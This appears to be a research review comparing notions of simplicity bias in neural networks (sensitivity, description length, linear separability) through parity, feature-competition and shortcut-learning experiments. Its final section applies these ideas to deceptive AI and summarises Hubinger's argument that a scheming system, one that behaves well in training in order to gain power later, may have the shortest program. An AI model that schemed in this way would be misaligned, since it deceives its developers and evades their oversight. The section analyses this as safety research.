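The notions give the same ranking in easy cases. For example, every measure that distinguishes first-bit from a random table ranks first-bit as simpler. The notions differ on parity, many linearly separable functions, and fast waves along a single direction. Most of the measures correlate across large samples of functions, so Mingard and colleagues don't worry much about which one they use. That is reasonable for claims about a whole population of functions, but the choice of measure can still change which of two particular functions counts as simpler.

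### One table for the running examples

The table adds a fifth function, all-ones, which returns 1 only when all seven bits are ones.

| Function on seven bits | Linearly separable | Degree | Average sensitivity | Family code (bits) | Lempel-Ziv score | Patterns in shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-ones | Yes | 7 | 0.11 | 10 | 17.5 | 1 |
| First-bit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 1 |
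| Majority | Yes | 7 | 2.19 | 10 | 70 | 35 |
| Parity | No | 7 | 7 | 10 | 91 | 64 |
| Random function | Almost certainly not | Usually 7 | about 3.5 | 130 | up to 179 | fewer than 64 |

The last three columns are description lengths in different languages. The family code is a rough scheme whose first two bits identify one of three families of functions. A function that copies one input bit needs three more bits to identify that input bit. A function that depends only on the number of ones in the input needs eight more, one for the answer to each number from zero to seven. Any other function needs 128 more, one for each answer in its full table. The last column counts the patterns in the shortest formula of the form "these bits have these values, or those bits have those values, or ...".

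Majority's scores follow from a few counts. A single flip can change its output only if the input has three or four ones. There are 35 inputs with four ones, and flipping any of those ones changes the output. There are also 35 inputs with three ones, and flipping any of their four zeros changes it. The average over all inputs is therefore

(35 × 4 + 35 × 4) / 128 = 280/128 ≈ 2.19

Any Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero coefficient. For seven-bit majority, the coefficient of the parity of all seven bits is the average product of the two functions over all 128 inputs, with outputs written as +1 and −1. Inputs with four, five, six and seven ones contribute −35 + 21 − 7 + 1 = −20 to the sum, and the other inputs contribute another −20, so the coefficient is −40/128, or about −0.31. Since this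 isn't zero, majority has degree 7, the same as parity.

In the family code, majority takes 2 + 8 = 10 bits, and its eight answers are 00001111. Parity also takes 10 bits, with the answers 01010101. A formula for majority needs one pattern for each of the 35 sets of four bits.

No two columns rank the functions in quite the same way. Degree puts all-ones level with parity, while average sensitivity puts them at opposite ends. Parity is more complex than a random table by sensitivity but far simpler by the family code. The three description lengths also disagree. Parity ties with majority in the family code but scores somewhat higher by Lempel-Ziv complexity, and parity and its opposite have the longest pattern formulas of all 2^128 functions. If the formula language included an "exclusive or" operation, parity would need only six of them.

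The table has no columns for bottleneck rank or learning order. Bottleneck rank is one for every non-constant function on seven bits, so it cannot distinguish them, and learning order is a property of a training run rather than of a function.

### A straight boundary can take 33 bits to name

Linearly separable functions of bits are also called threshold functions, because the output depends on whether a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. *A Lower Bound of the Number of Threshold Functions* (2018) describes a geometric way to count them. Each input divides the space of possible weights and thresholds in two, with one side for each output. On seven bits, the 128 possible inputs together divide the space into chambers. All the settings within a chamber compute the same function, and different chambers compute different functions, so the number of chambers equals the number of functions.

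*Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the number of threshold functions of seven bits as 8,378,070,864, or about 2^32.96. The sequence starts at zero bits, so it is easy to read off the wrong term, but the small cases confirm the position. There are 14 threshold functions of two bits, which is all 16 functions except XOR and its opposite, and 104 of three bits.

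*Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) gets the same figure for three bits by a different method. For each of the 256 functions, it finds the direction that needs the fewest cuts. The two constant functions need none, 102 need one, 126 need two, and 26, including three-bit parity, need three. Along any direction, one can go from the lowest input to the highest by switching the n bits one at a time. Each switch raises the position and changes the parity, so n-bit parity needs at least n cuts.

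Giving each threshold function on seven bits its own number takes 33 bits per function, and no code can do much better for most of them. Only 2^30 − 1 strings are shorter than 30 bits, so at least 87% of these functions need 30 bits or more in any code. Parity needs about ten bits in the family code. A learner biased toward straight boundaries would therefore rank parity and a typical threshold function in the opposite order from a learner biased toward short descriptions.

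The disagreement has limits, because 33 bits is still far below the 128 needed for a random table. Linear separability also guarantees low average sensitivity, and no threshold function on seven bits can exceed majority's 2.19. Switching a given bit from zero to one always moves the weighted sum in the same direction, so it can't raise the output at one input and lower it at another. If we write all values as +1 and −1 and reverse the signs of some bits where necessary, the average sensitivity of such a function equals the average of its output multiplied by the sum of the bits. That average is largest when the output always has the same sign as the sum, as it does for majority.

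The converse fails. Parity on just two of the seven bits has an average sensitivity of 2, but no straight boundary computes it.

### How networks fare on parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that two of these notions rank differently, because a short program computes it but its sensitivity is the highest possible. A general bias toward short programs should lead networks to learn parity from few examples, while a bias toward low sensitivity should lead them to learn a less sensitive function whenever one fits the training data.

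In an appendix, Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on parity. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 five-bit inputs did worse than random guessing on the other 16. Networks trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs generalised well. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may partly explain the difference.

A preference for insensitive functions explains the five-bit failure. Changing any one bit of an input flips its parity, so a learner that gives an unseen input the same label as the inputs one bit away will tend to do worse than chance. No learner beats chance on average over all possible targets, so one that beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. Mingard and colleagues cite parity as an example of this trade-off, since networks do badly on it but well on simpler functions.

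The same preference for low sensitivity predicts the wrong result on seven bits. When 100 of the 128 inputs are used for training, an unseen input has on average about 5.5 of its seven neighbours in the training set, all with the opposite label. The least sensitive function that fits the training data would give the wrong answer on nearly all of the 28 unseen inputs. The networks mostly gave the right answers, as a learner that looked for a short rule would.

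Neither notion accounts for both results. A network might learn an insensitive function when many of them fit the data, and a regular pattern when almost every function that fits is sensitive. These experiments don't test that explanation, and the training sets also differed in the share of inputs they covered. The success on seven bits doesn't carry over to long strings, since transformers struggle with parity over 40 or 100 bits.

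### The same compression score, a different fate

Mingard and colleagues' appendix includes two five-bit functions that have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity. One returns the fourth bit, so its truth table repeats 0011 eight times. The other returns 1 when the last two bits are equal, so its table repeats 1001 eight times. The rule described earlier cuts each string into four words, whether it is read forward or backward, so both functions score 5 × 4 = 20.

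| Five-bit function | Lempel-Ziv score | Average sensitivity | Linearly separable | Trained on 16 of 32 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-bit | 20 | 1 | Yes | Networks learn it |
| Agreement of the last two bits | 20 | 2 | No | Networks do less well |

The agreement function never appeared among 10^8 random networks. A uniform choice among the 2^32 five-bit tables would produce any given table with a probability of about 2.3 × 10^(−10), so the agreement function could be 40 times as likely as that and still easily be missed in 10^8 draws. The result shows that the function is much rarer than the most common simple ones, but not that random networks produce it less often than a uniform choice would.

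Sensitivity predicts generalisation better than compressibility does here. Under the agreement function, an input shares its label with three of its five neighbours on five-bit strings, and with five of its seven neighbours on seven-bit strings. Copying the neighbours' label should therefore work poorly on five-bit strings and well on seven-bit strings. Mingard and colleagues found good generalisation on the seven-bit version, again with 100 training inputs.

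They also draw on an argument by Dingle and colleagues about outputs that are simple but improbable. In a map from weights to functions, an output whose probability falls far below the limit set by its complexity must come from weights that are themselves unusually simple, meaning they have short descriptions. Almost all settings of the weights are complex, so few produce such functions, and the combined probability of these functions is small. Sampling random networks will therefore rarely turn up the functions that compressibility and probability rank differently.

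### A fast wave along one direction

Functions of continuous inputs come apart in the same way. Take a wave that completes 50 cycles as the input moves across its range in a single direction:

f(x) = sin(2π · 50 · w · x)

Here w is a fixed direction, and w · x runs from 0 to 1. The output depends on only one direction, so the function has rank one. The formula is short if w is easy to describe, for example if it picks out a single input coordinate. But the wave oscillates fast, and dividing the inputs into two classes by its sign takes 99 cuts.

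A wave's description length barely grows with its frequency. Writing a whole number near k takes about log₂ k bits, so raising the frequency from 5 to 5,000 adds only about ten bits to the formula, while the number of cuts rises from 9 to 9,999. Parity is also a wave. If its output is +1 for an even number of ones and −1 for an odd number, it equals cos(π × number of ones), which oscillates along the direction in which the number of ones increases.

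A function can also have a long description but be simple by other measures. A linear classifier for 28 × 28 pixel digits has one flat boundary, rank one and the lowest frequency a non-constant function can have. If its 784 weights follow no pattern and each takes eight bits, storing them requires 6,272 bits. This classifier is then far more complex than the fast wave by description length, yet networks learn linear classifiers readily and learn fast waves late or not at all.

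### Seven rules or one layer

Description length may also depend on the resources a program needs to run. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) introduced ALTA, a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights. An ALTA program uses attention to move information between positions. It applies transition rules within each position, and each rule sets a variable when other variables have specified values. The number of rules gives a description length in a language that matches the architecture.

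They wrote several programs for parity, two of which matter here:

- The sequential program walks along the string, one position per layer, and flips a running answer whenever it meets a one. It needs seven rules. A string of 20 bits takes 19 layers, all with the same weights.
- The counting program uses attention to find the total number of ones in a single step, and then looks up whether that total is odd. It needs one layer and 31 rules, because the rules list the possible totals separately.

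These rule counts are for "minimal" versions, from which Shaw and colleagues removed everything that made no difference on training strings of up to 20 bits. On strings of 21 to 40 bits, the minimal sequential program is right at every length, while the minimal counting program fails only on strings with more ones than any training string had, because it has no rules for larger totals.

Every transformer variant that Shaw and colleagues trained on inputs and answers alone behaved like the counting program, handling some longer strings but not larger numbers of ones. In principle, a transformer that shared its weights across enough layers could have learned the sequential program, at least for strings no longer than its number of layers. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the transformers' bias in this setting does not follow the number of rules and fits better with a preference for programs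 that need few layers.

They report a similar result on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their ALTA program solves all of it, but needs up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Trained transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help.

One could try to correct description length by adding a penalty for running time. Mingard and colleagues describe such a score, associated with Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This penalty is too small to change the ranking here, because going from one layer to 19 adds log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, while 24 extra rules add at least 24 bits if each rule takes at least one. The penalty per layer would have to be much larger for the counting program to score as simpler.

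The evidence is indirect, because Shaw and colleagues compared patterns of success and failure and did not look for either program inside the trained networks. Optimisation could also explain the result without any preference for shallow programs, since a chain of 19 steps may give gradient descent little to improve until most of the chain works. When Shaw and colleagues supervised the intermediate steps of the sequential program as well as the answers, the trained network generalised to all the lengths they tested. The architecture could therefore learn the short program, but training on the answers alone did not lead to it.

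### Choosing a language that fits the architecture

Later work still uses program length but measures it in a different language. RASP is an earlier language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and Zhou and colleagues had conjectured that transformers learn the simplest RASP program that fits the training data. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs, then intervening on the parts to find a small subprogram sufficient for the behaviour. They often recovered simple programs from transformers that generalised to longer inputs.

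The recovered programs are better evidence about mechanism than Shaw and colleagues' comparison of behaviour, and they favour the view that networks find short programs. They don't contradict the parity result, because they came from transformers that had succeeded on longer inputs, and the transformers trained on parity largely had not.

Parity scores very differently under C-RASP, a variant of RASP built around counting. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) lists parity among the tasks that no C-RASP program can express. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 bits reached 85.1% accuracy on parity at those lengths, 62.3% on strings of 51 to 100 bits and 54.2% on strings of 101 to 150. They were nearly perfect on majority, which C-RASP can express, even on the longer strings.

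*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree. A version of parity with a size limit k does have a C-RASP formula, but the formula's size grows in proportion to k, while the formula for a comparable counting task grows only with a power of log k. The theory's upper limit on the number of training examples a transformer needs to handle longer strings is therefore exponential for parity and only moderate for the counting task. Because these are upper limits, a long formula doesn't prove that learning must fail, but they do match the failures found in experiments.

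When descriptions are written in C-RASP, description length and sensitivity both classify parity as complex. This only partly supports description length, because the result depends on the choice of language. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a fixed constant from one general-purpose language to another, so the choice matters little for very long descriptions. But the functions in this section have descriptions of five, ten or 33 bits, and the constant can easily be larger than the differences between them. C-RASP isn't a general-purpose language, so that bound doesn't cover it. Its advantage is that researchers designed it around what transformers can compute, which makes a description length in C-RASP partly a measure of availability.

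A single program length can also obscure separate requirements for a network's depth and width. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) matches a C-RASP program of depth k to a k-layer transformer with fixed numerical precision. The number of variables in the program affects the transformer's width, at about two units per variable in the standard construction. A long, shallow program therefore needs a wide network, while a short, deep one needs many layers. Shaw and colleagues' transformers behaved as if extra rules added little complexity and extra layers added a lot, a difference that a combined total can't represent.

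Training can penalise description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have training objectives whose minimum gives the best possible compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant, as the available resources grow. It also finds that such objectives may be hard to optimise. So even when the objective explicitly rewards short programs, training will favour them only if the optimiser can find them.

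### Why the measures correlate anyway

The counterexamples are compatible with the view that the measures usually agree across many functions. Mingard and colleagues review the evidence for this view. On functions of bits, Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates well with the length of the shortest logical formula and with the critical sample ratio. Sensitivity also correlated with other measures for functions computed by transformers and LSTMs. *Neural Redshift* found close agreement between its three scores on untrained networks.

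They also found that the choice of measure hardly affects their conclusion that large weights weaken a general bias toward simple functions. They scored random tanh networks by compressibility, by formula length and by class imbalance alone. The three distributions differed in detail, but by every score the networks with large weights came much closer to random tables than those with ordinary weights did.

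Paren expects the measures to agree in practice too, but his own experiments cannot test this. Each of his features is the parity of a hidden half of d bits, and he makes a feature harder by raising d. At d = 8 the parity covers four bits, so its average sensitivity, degree and number of cuts are all 4, and specifying which of the 70 possible halves it uses takes about 6 bits. At d = 20 those three measures are all 10, and specifying one of the 184,756 possible halves takes about 17.5 bits. Because he constructs the features so that all of these measures rise with d, they have to rank the features alike.

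The correlation between two measures depends on which functions are sampled. Sampling tables uniformly would be almost useless, since nearly all of them have an average sensitivity within 0.5 of 3.5. The sample also needs simple functions, and an easy way to get them is to make one output much more common than the other. If a share p of the 128 inputs return 1 and these inputs follow no pattern, the average sensitivity is about 7 × 2p(1 − p), and an efficient code for the table takes about 128 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

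| Share of inputs that return 1 | Average sensitivity | Bits to encode the table |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 128 |
| 25% | 2.6 | 104 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 60 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 18 |

The two measures fall together, although none of these tables contains a regular pattern. Samples in actual studies are similar to some extent. Mingard and colleagues generate targets of varying complexity by shuffling a block of ones followed by zeros, a method they say strongly favours lopsided tables. Random networks also produce lopsided functions unusually often. First-bit, majority and parity all return 1 on exactly half the inputs, so a correlation that comes from class imbalance gives no information about how to rank them.

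Valle Pérez and colleagues found that errors on balanced targets rose with both compressibility and sensitivity scores, so the two measures must have something in common besides class imbalance. But even two measures that are almost perfectly correlated can disagree completely about a few functions. Suppose two measures rank 1,000 functions identically except for one, which is the simplest by one measure and the most complex by the other. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, is still 0.994. With ten functions at opposite ends of the two rankings, it is 0.94.

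Even a few exceptions to the correlation matter, because arguments from simplicity usually compare two specific rules that fit the same training data. Such rules have to give the same answer on every training input, so they will often have a similar class balance, which removes much of the variation that makes the measures correlate. For example, a network that has learned every label on the 32 inputs where majority and parity both agree with first-bit could have learned either majority or parity. Majority is simpler by average sensitivity (2.19, against 7 for parity), but the family code gives both ten bits, and parity could well be shorter in a language with "exclusive or" as a basic operation.

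## When features compete, which notion predicts the one used?

Finding out which feature a network will rely on takes experiments, because ranking functions by simplicity is not enough to determine it. These experiments train networks on data where several features predict the label, then test them on data where those features predict different labels. Networks usually rely on the feature they can extract most easily, sometimes even when a harder feature predicts the label better. None of the notions in the earlier sections accounts for all the results. The scores that best predict which feature is used come from training or probing networks, which limits what they can explain.

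### Features that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on small images of coloured shapes. Colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the training label perfectly, so a network could use any of them. In the test images, these features varied independently. With three classes, a network that classifies by colour alone gets every answer right when the test labels follow colour, but only a third right when they follow shape.

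A fully connected network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. The ranking held across ten random starts, and when Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, scale ranked first. On photographs of faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none of these dominated as colour had.

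Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by description length. To approximate Kolmogorov complexity, they varied the width of ResNet20 and counted the parameters of the smallest version that could fit a feature's labels with less than 1% training error. They also estimated how much of the weight space leads to a network that uses each feature. They first trained a network to use one feature, then moved its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the images where all features agreed. The further they could move the weights before the retrained network switched to another feature, the larger the first feature's "basin of attraction".

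| Feature | Parameters needed | Rank by ResNet20's reliance | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the reliance ranking exactly, and the basins match it except for the features scale and shape. Scimeca and colleagues argue that solutions based on simple features fill more of the weight space, so training is more likely to end at one. As evidence, they traced a curve of near-zero loss from a colour-based solution to an orientation-based one, and the networks along it used colour until close to the orientation end.

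This evidence about volume is indirect. A single curve samples very little of a high-dimensional space, and a basin shows where gradient descent ends up, which depends on the training path as well as the number of solutions. The experiment also can't separate description length from linear separability or function frequency. Colour is simple by those two notions as well, because a linear function of the pixels can identify it by comparing the totals of the red, green and blue channels.

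Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for a predictor in the untrained network. They generated images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the network's upper layers. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on labels that two features predicted perfectly. Afterwards, colour was still easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture. The less readable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though it predicted every label.

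These image experiments measured what a linear classifier could recover from a network, which isn't the same as what the network relies on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show how much the two can differ. They trained a network on strings of 32 bits with two outputs, one that copied a single bit and one that gave the parity of four others. Because each feature had its own output, they did not compete, and the network learned both perfectly. But the copied bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. The variation due to the copied bit kept growing long after the network had learned to copy it, especially while the network was learning the parity.

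Lampinen and colleagues used the same set-up to separate complexity from learning order. When they trained the network on the parity first and added the copied bit later, the gap narrowed, but the copied bit still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can represent a parity in many ways, for instance by responding to particular combinations of the four bits. When they counted all the variation due to such combinations and also trained the parity first, the gap disappeared. Learning a feature first therefore strengthens its representation, but because the features didn't compete, the experiment can't show that the network also relies on it more.

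Representation strength does not always follow simplicity. On images of coloured, textured shapes, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. The strength of a representation does not reliably show reliance here, because the networks classified all three features correctly.

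### When the easier feature predicts less well

Hermann and Lampinen used strings of bits to test which of two features networks rely on. One half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried one that required an XOR computation. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the rate for the linear feature varied between 50% and 100%. After training fully connected networks on 256 examples, they measured reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative in the test data.

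When the linear feature was only weakly predictive, the networks relied on the XOR feature. They switched to the linear feature before it became as accurate as the XOR feature, and already relied more on it when it was right 80% of the time. The linear feature was also easier to read from an untrained network. But it is also simpler than the XOR feature in terms of linear separability, sensitivity and description length, so this experiment can't show which of these four notions predicts the feature used.

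A better test changes a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, without changing the kind of rule it needs. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, ran such a test by varying availability separately from predictivity, the share of examples in which the feature indicates the right label. Each of their inputs is a list of 100 numbers that combines two hidden features, a less predictive "shortcut" z_s and a more predictive "core" feature z_c:

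x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The directions w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. The amplifications α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The optimal boundary for either feature alone is at zero, so each has a piece count of one.

The statistically best classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues measured only a network's reliance beyond that level. They tested each trained network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features and scored it by comparing how closely its answers followed the sign of each feature. They then subtracted the best classifier's score.

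When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For example, an 85% predictive shortcut produced this bias when it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, which showed little of it.

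Linear separability, rank and description length can't explain these results because they don't distinguish the two features. Both features are linearly separable, and a rule based on either one alone depends on one direction and takes about as many bits to write down. Low input sensitivity does distinguish them. A feature with a small amplification barely changes the input, so a function that uses it has to respond more steeply. But this is also true in a linear network, where the bias was almost absent, so low sensitivity is at best part of the explanation.

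Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer through the neural tangent kernel. Let μ be a feature's average distance from zero in each class, in units of its spread, so that a more predictive feature has a larger μ. They conclude that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

amplification × μ

while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. By this rule, the shortcut needs only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification to win. The rule is about direction, though, and says little about the size of the bias. Sensitivity here means how a prediction score responds to rescaling a feature, and the two features' derivatives are identical up to the eighth order. The proof also approximates the kernel by a quadratic function and assumes little spread within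 each class.

Enlarging an object in a picture can work like amplifying the feature it carries. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the features were equally predictive, ResNet18 relied more on the colour of the larger object. When the shortcut's object was four times as large as the other, the network was biased toward the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This may be one reason networks often classify photographs by the background, which usually covers more of the picture than the object does.

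They then trained ResNet18 on photographs of water birds and land birds. The bird predicted the label in 99% of the training images, and the experimenters varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on test images where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than it would for a statistically ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on those images.

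### Paying for the rule and for its mistakes

These experiments suggest a trade-off in which a network gives up some accuracy for a feature that is easier to use. Marty and colleagues put both sides of the trade-off in bits, using a two-part code for the labels of N training examples:

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

Encoding a label takes almost no bits when a rule predicts it confidently and correctly, but one bit when the rule only guesses between two classes.

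Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 bits per label to encode, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.05. If each rule is equally confident on every example, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 97% and 99.4%. The complex rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.15 bits per label, so the two totals are equal at 900/0.15 = 6,000 examples.

| Training examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
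|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 6,000 | 1,300 bits | 1,300 bits |
| 20,000 | 4,100 bits | 2,000 bits |

A learner that minimises the total would use the simple rule below 6,000 examples and the complex one above.

To apply this to networks, Marty and colleagues need to know how many bits a feature's rule takes. They use prequential coding, which encodes labels in blocks. A network trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next block, a new network then trains on the longer list, and so on. Early blocks are expensive because the network has seen few examples. The extra cost, compared with what the final network would have needed for the same labels, counts as the description of the rule. For example, suppose the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 100 cost 0.4, and all later ones cost 0.2. The rule then takes

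100 × (1 − 0.2) + 100 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 100 bits

Marty and colleagues estimated this cost for each feature separately, using data in which they had shuffled all the other features. From these costs, they predicted the number of training examples at which a network would switch features on the original data. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit was at least 5, and each image carried other features besides the digit:

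- In the first scenario, the digit's colour predicted the label 75% of the time and its shape always did. Networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many.
- In the second, shape was right only 85% of the time. A strip of pixels at the edge of the image held one of 100 patterns, and each pattern indicated which of two opposite colour codes applied. Colour was useless without the pattern, but the two together always gave the label. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on shape. With more, they moved to the patterns, which would be no help on images with new patterns.

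Across many variations of these tasks, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, making the colour less predictive made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more patterns delayed the second. But the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change from one feature to the other. Marty and colleagues compare only rules that use separate sets of features, so they don't consider rules that mix shape and colour.

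The two-part code can also account for Hermann and Lampinen's result on binary inputs. Encoding each label takes about 0.72 bits given the linear feature, which is right 80% of the time, and about 0.47 bits given the XOR feature, which is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples, the XOR feature saves about 65 bits. If the XOR rule takes over 65 more bits to describe than the linear one, the linear feature gives the shorter total. The theory predicts that the networks would have switched to the XOR feature with more data.

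Shah and colleagues' networks are harder to reconcile with the theory because they kept relying on the noisy linear feature. By the earlier rough count, relying on that feature gives the shorter total description only if a slab rule takes about 4,000 more bits to encode than the linear one. Under prequential coding, it would take that many more if a network trained on slabs alone guessed at chance for its first 4,000 examples and was right from then on. The result therefore refutes the theory only if networks can learn the slabs from far fewer than 4,000 examples.

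### Scores that come from a learner

Prequential coding avoids that refutation by making description length depend on how quickly a network learns. Marty and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a simple model is one that a network can learn from few samples. But if a feature's code is short because networks learn it quickly, the short code can't explain why they learn it quickly. This is close to the circularity of defining simple patterns as those learned early, though milder, because Marty and colleagues measure each feature's description length in a separate training run before making a numerical prediction about the competition, and that prediction could have been wrong.

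The other scores depend on a network to different degrees:

| Score | How researchers obtain it | Does it use the competition itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Readability before training (Hermann and Lampinen) | Linear classifier on an untrained network | No |
| Parameters needed (Scimeca and colleagues) | Training networks of different widths on one feature | No |
| Amplification or object size (Hermann and colleagues) | Set by the experimenter | No |
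| Availability of the background in photographs (Hermann and colleagues) | Reliance beyond the statistical ideal | Yes |
| Prequential code length (Marty and colleagues) | Learning curve on one feature | No |

The photograph experiment comes closest to circular reasoning. Hermann and colleagues observed that networks relied on the background more than its predictivity warranted, and concluded that the background was more available than the bird. Availability can't then explain the reliance it was inferred from. Their changes to the background's size and colour do provide evidence for that explanation, because they chose the changes in advance and the networks' reliance shifted as expected.

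Availability may also be hard to measure separately from predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the label increased. When a dataset contains several shortcuts, the same measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

*Understanding visual feature reliance through the lens of complexity* (Fel et al., 2024) uses a different score. According to Paren, it measures the computation needed to extract a visual feature using V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can recover. The score therefore depends on the family. Choosing the family before looking at which features a network uses prevents the most direct form of circularity, but if the family resembles the network, the score will still reflect much of what makes a feature easy for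 that network.

The most informative experiments change a property of the feature that doesn't depend on any network, such as the number of pixel patterns in Marty and colleagues' task. More patterns mean more to memorise under almost any coding scheme, and adding them delayed the switch. This is evidence that description length affects which feature a network uses. Hermann and colleagues' amplification experiment is evidence that signal strength also does, because the features in that experiment need equally short rules.

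### The same parities in two architectures

The difficulty of Paren's parity features rises with the number of bits, d, so it also doesn't depend on any network. Paren compared a three-layer fully connected network with a small GPT-like transformer. Both learned parities up to d = 16 when given one noiseless feature, 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples.

More data helped the fully connected network, but too much hurt the transformer. With ten times as many examples and the same number of steps, the fully connected network could learn parities up to d = 22. The transformer did best with 8,000 examples, and with fresh examples at every step it failed on any parity larger than d = 10. It was failing to fit the data rather than to generalise, since with 80,000 examples and d = 18 its accuracy was only 50.6% even on the training set. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion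 to the data, the largest parity the transformer could learn rose from d = 14 with 2,400 examples to d = 20 with 240,000.

Larger parities are harder for both architectures. On features that sometimes gave the wrong label, however, the transformer lost relatively more accuracy than the fully connected network as the parity grew, and relatively less as the noise increased.

That difference need not change which of two features a network uses. In one experiment, Paren kept an 8-bit feature 85% predictive and varied the size and predictivity of a second feature. A transformer and a fully connected network gave similar results, and with 80,000 or more examples both learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' prediction that enough data overcomes a preference for the easier feature. The transformer's training budget grew with the data, but the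 fully connected network's did not.

The architectures differed more clearly when the data had five weak features and one strong one. Each weak feature had between 2 and 6 bits and was right 60% of the time, so a majority vote among all five would be right about 68% of the time. The strong feature was always right but could have as many as 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly but usually failed to learn the strong feature when it had 10 bits or more. With fresh examples at every step, the fully connected network improved in every case, while the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 examples and failed to learn the strong feature when it had many bits.

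Another dataset had five features, ranging from 4 bits and 60% predictivity to 12 bits and 100% predictivity. With 8,000 training examples, the transformer reached about 78% accuracy on new data, far above the best fully connected network, which mostly memorised its training set. With much more data, the fully connected network did better.

Two networks can therefore use different features even when the same features are hard for both. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the architecture, because the networks in Paren also differed in size and training. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network. Paren also trained the transformer with a lower learning rate and applied weight decay and dropout only to it.

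## Which notion do arguments about deceptive AI rely on?

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Some arguments that training will produce such systems appeal to simplicity bias, and so do some arguments that it won't. These arguments resemble the experiments with competing features, because several goals would lead a system to behave the same way in training, so something besides the training data must determine which goal it ends up with. The main simplicity argument for scheming relies on description length, while a prominent reply relies on low function frequency and shallow computation. None of the experiments in the earlier sections measured any of these properties for a goal.

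### The goal with the shortest code

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, supposes that training is so varied that a system can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of system would then perform perfectly in training:

- One has the developers' objective as its own goal.
- Another has a goal that points to the objective, such as doing whatever a particular person wants.
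- A schemer has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and works out that it will get more coins later if it plays along for now.

To compare them, Hubinger treats the length of a system's program as a sum:

program length = world model + planning procedure + goal

All three systems need much the same world model and planning procedure, so their programs differ in length only because their goals do. The first system's goal must spell out the whole objective, and the second's must contain a pointer precise enough that it never picks out the wrong thing. The schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal. As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the first two goals get longer and the schemer's stays the same. Hubinger concludes that the schemer eventually has the shortest program.

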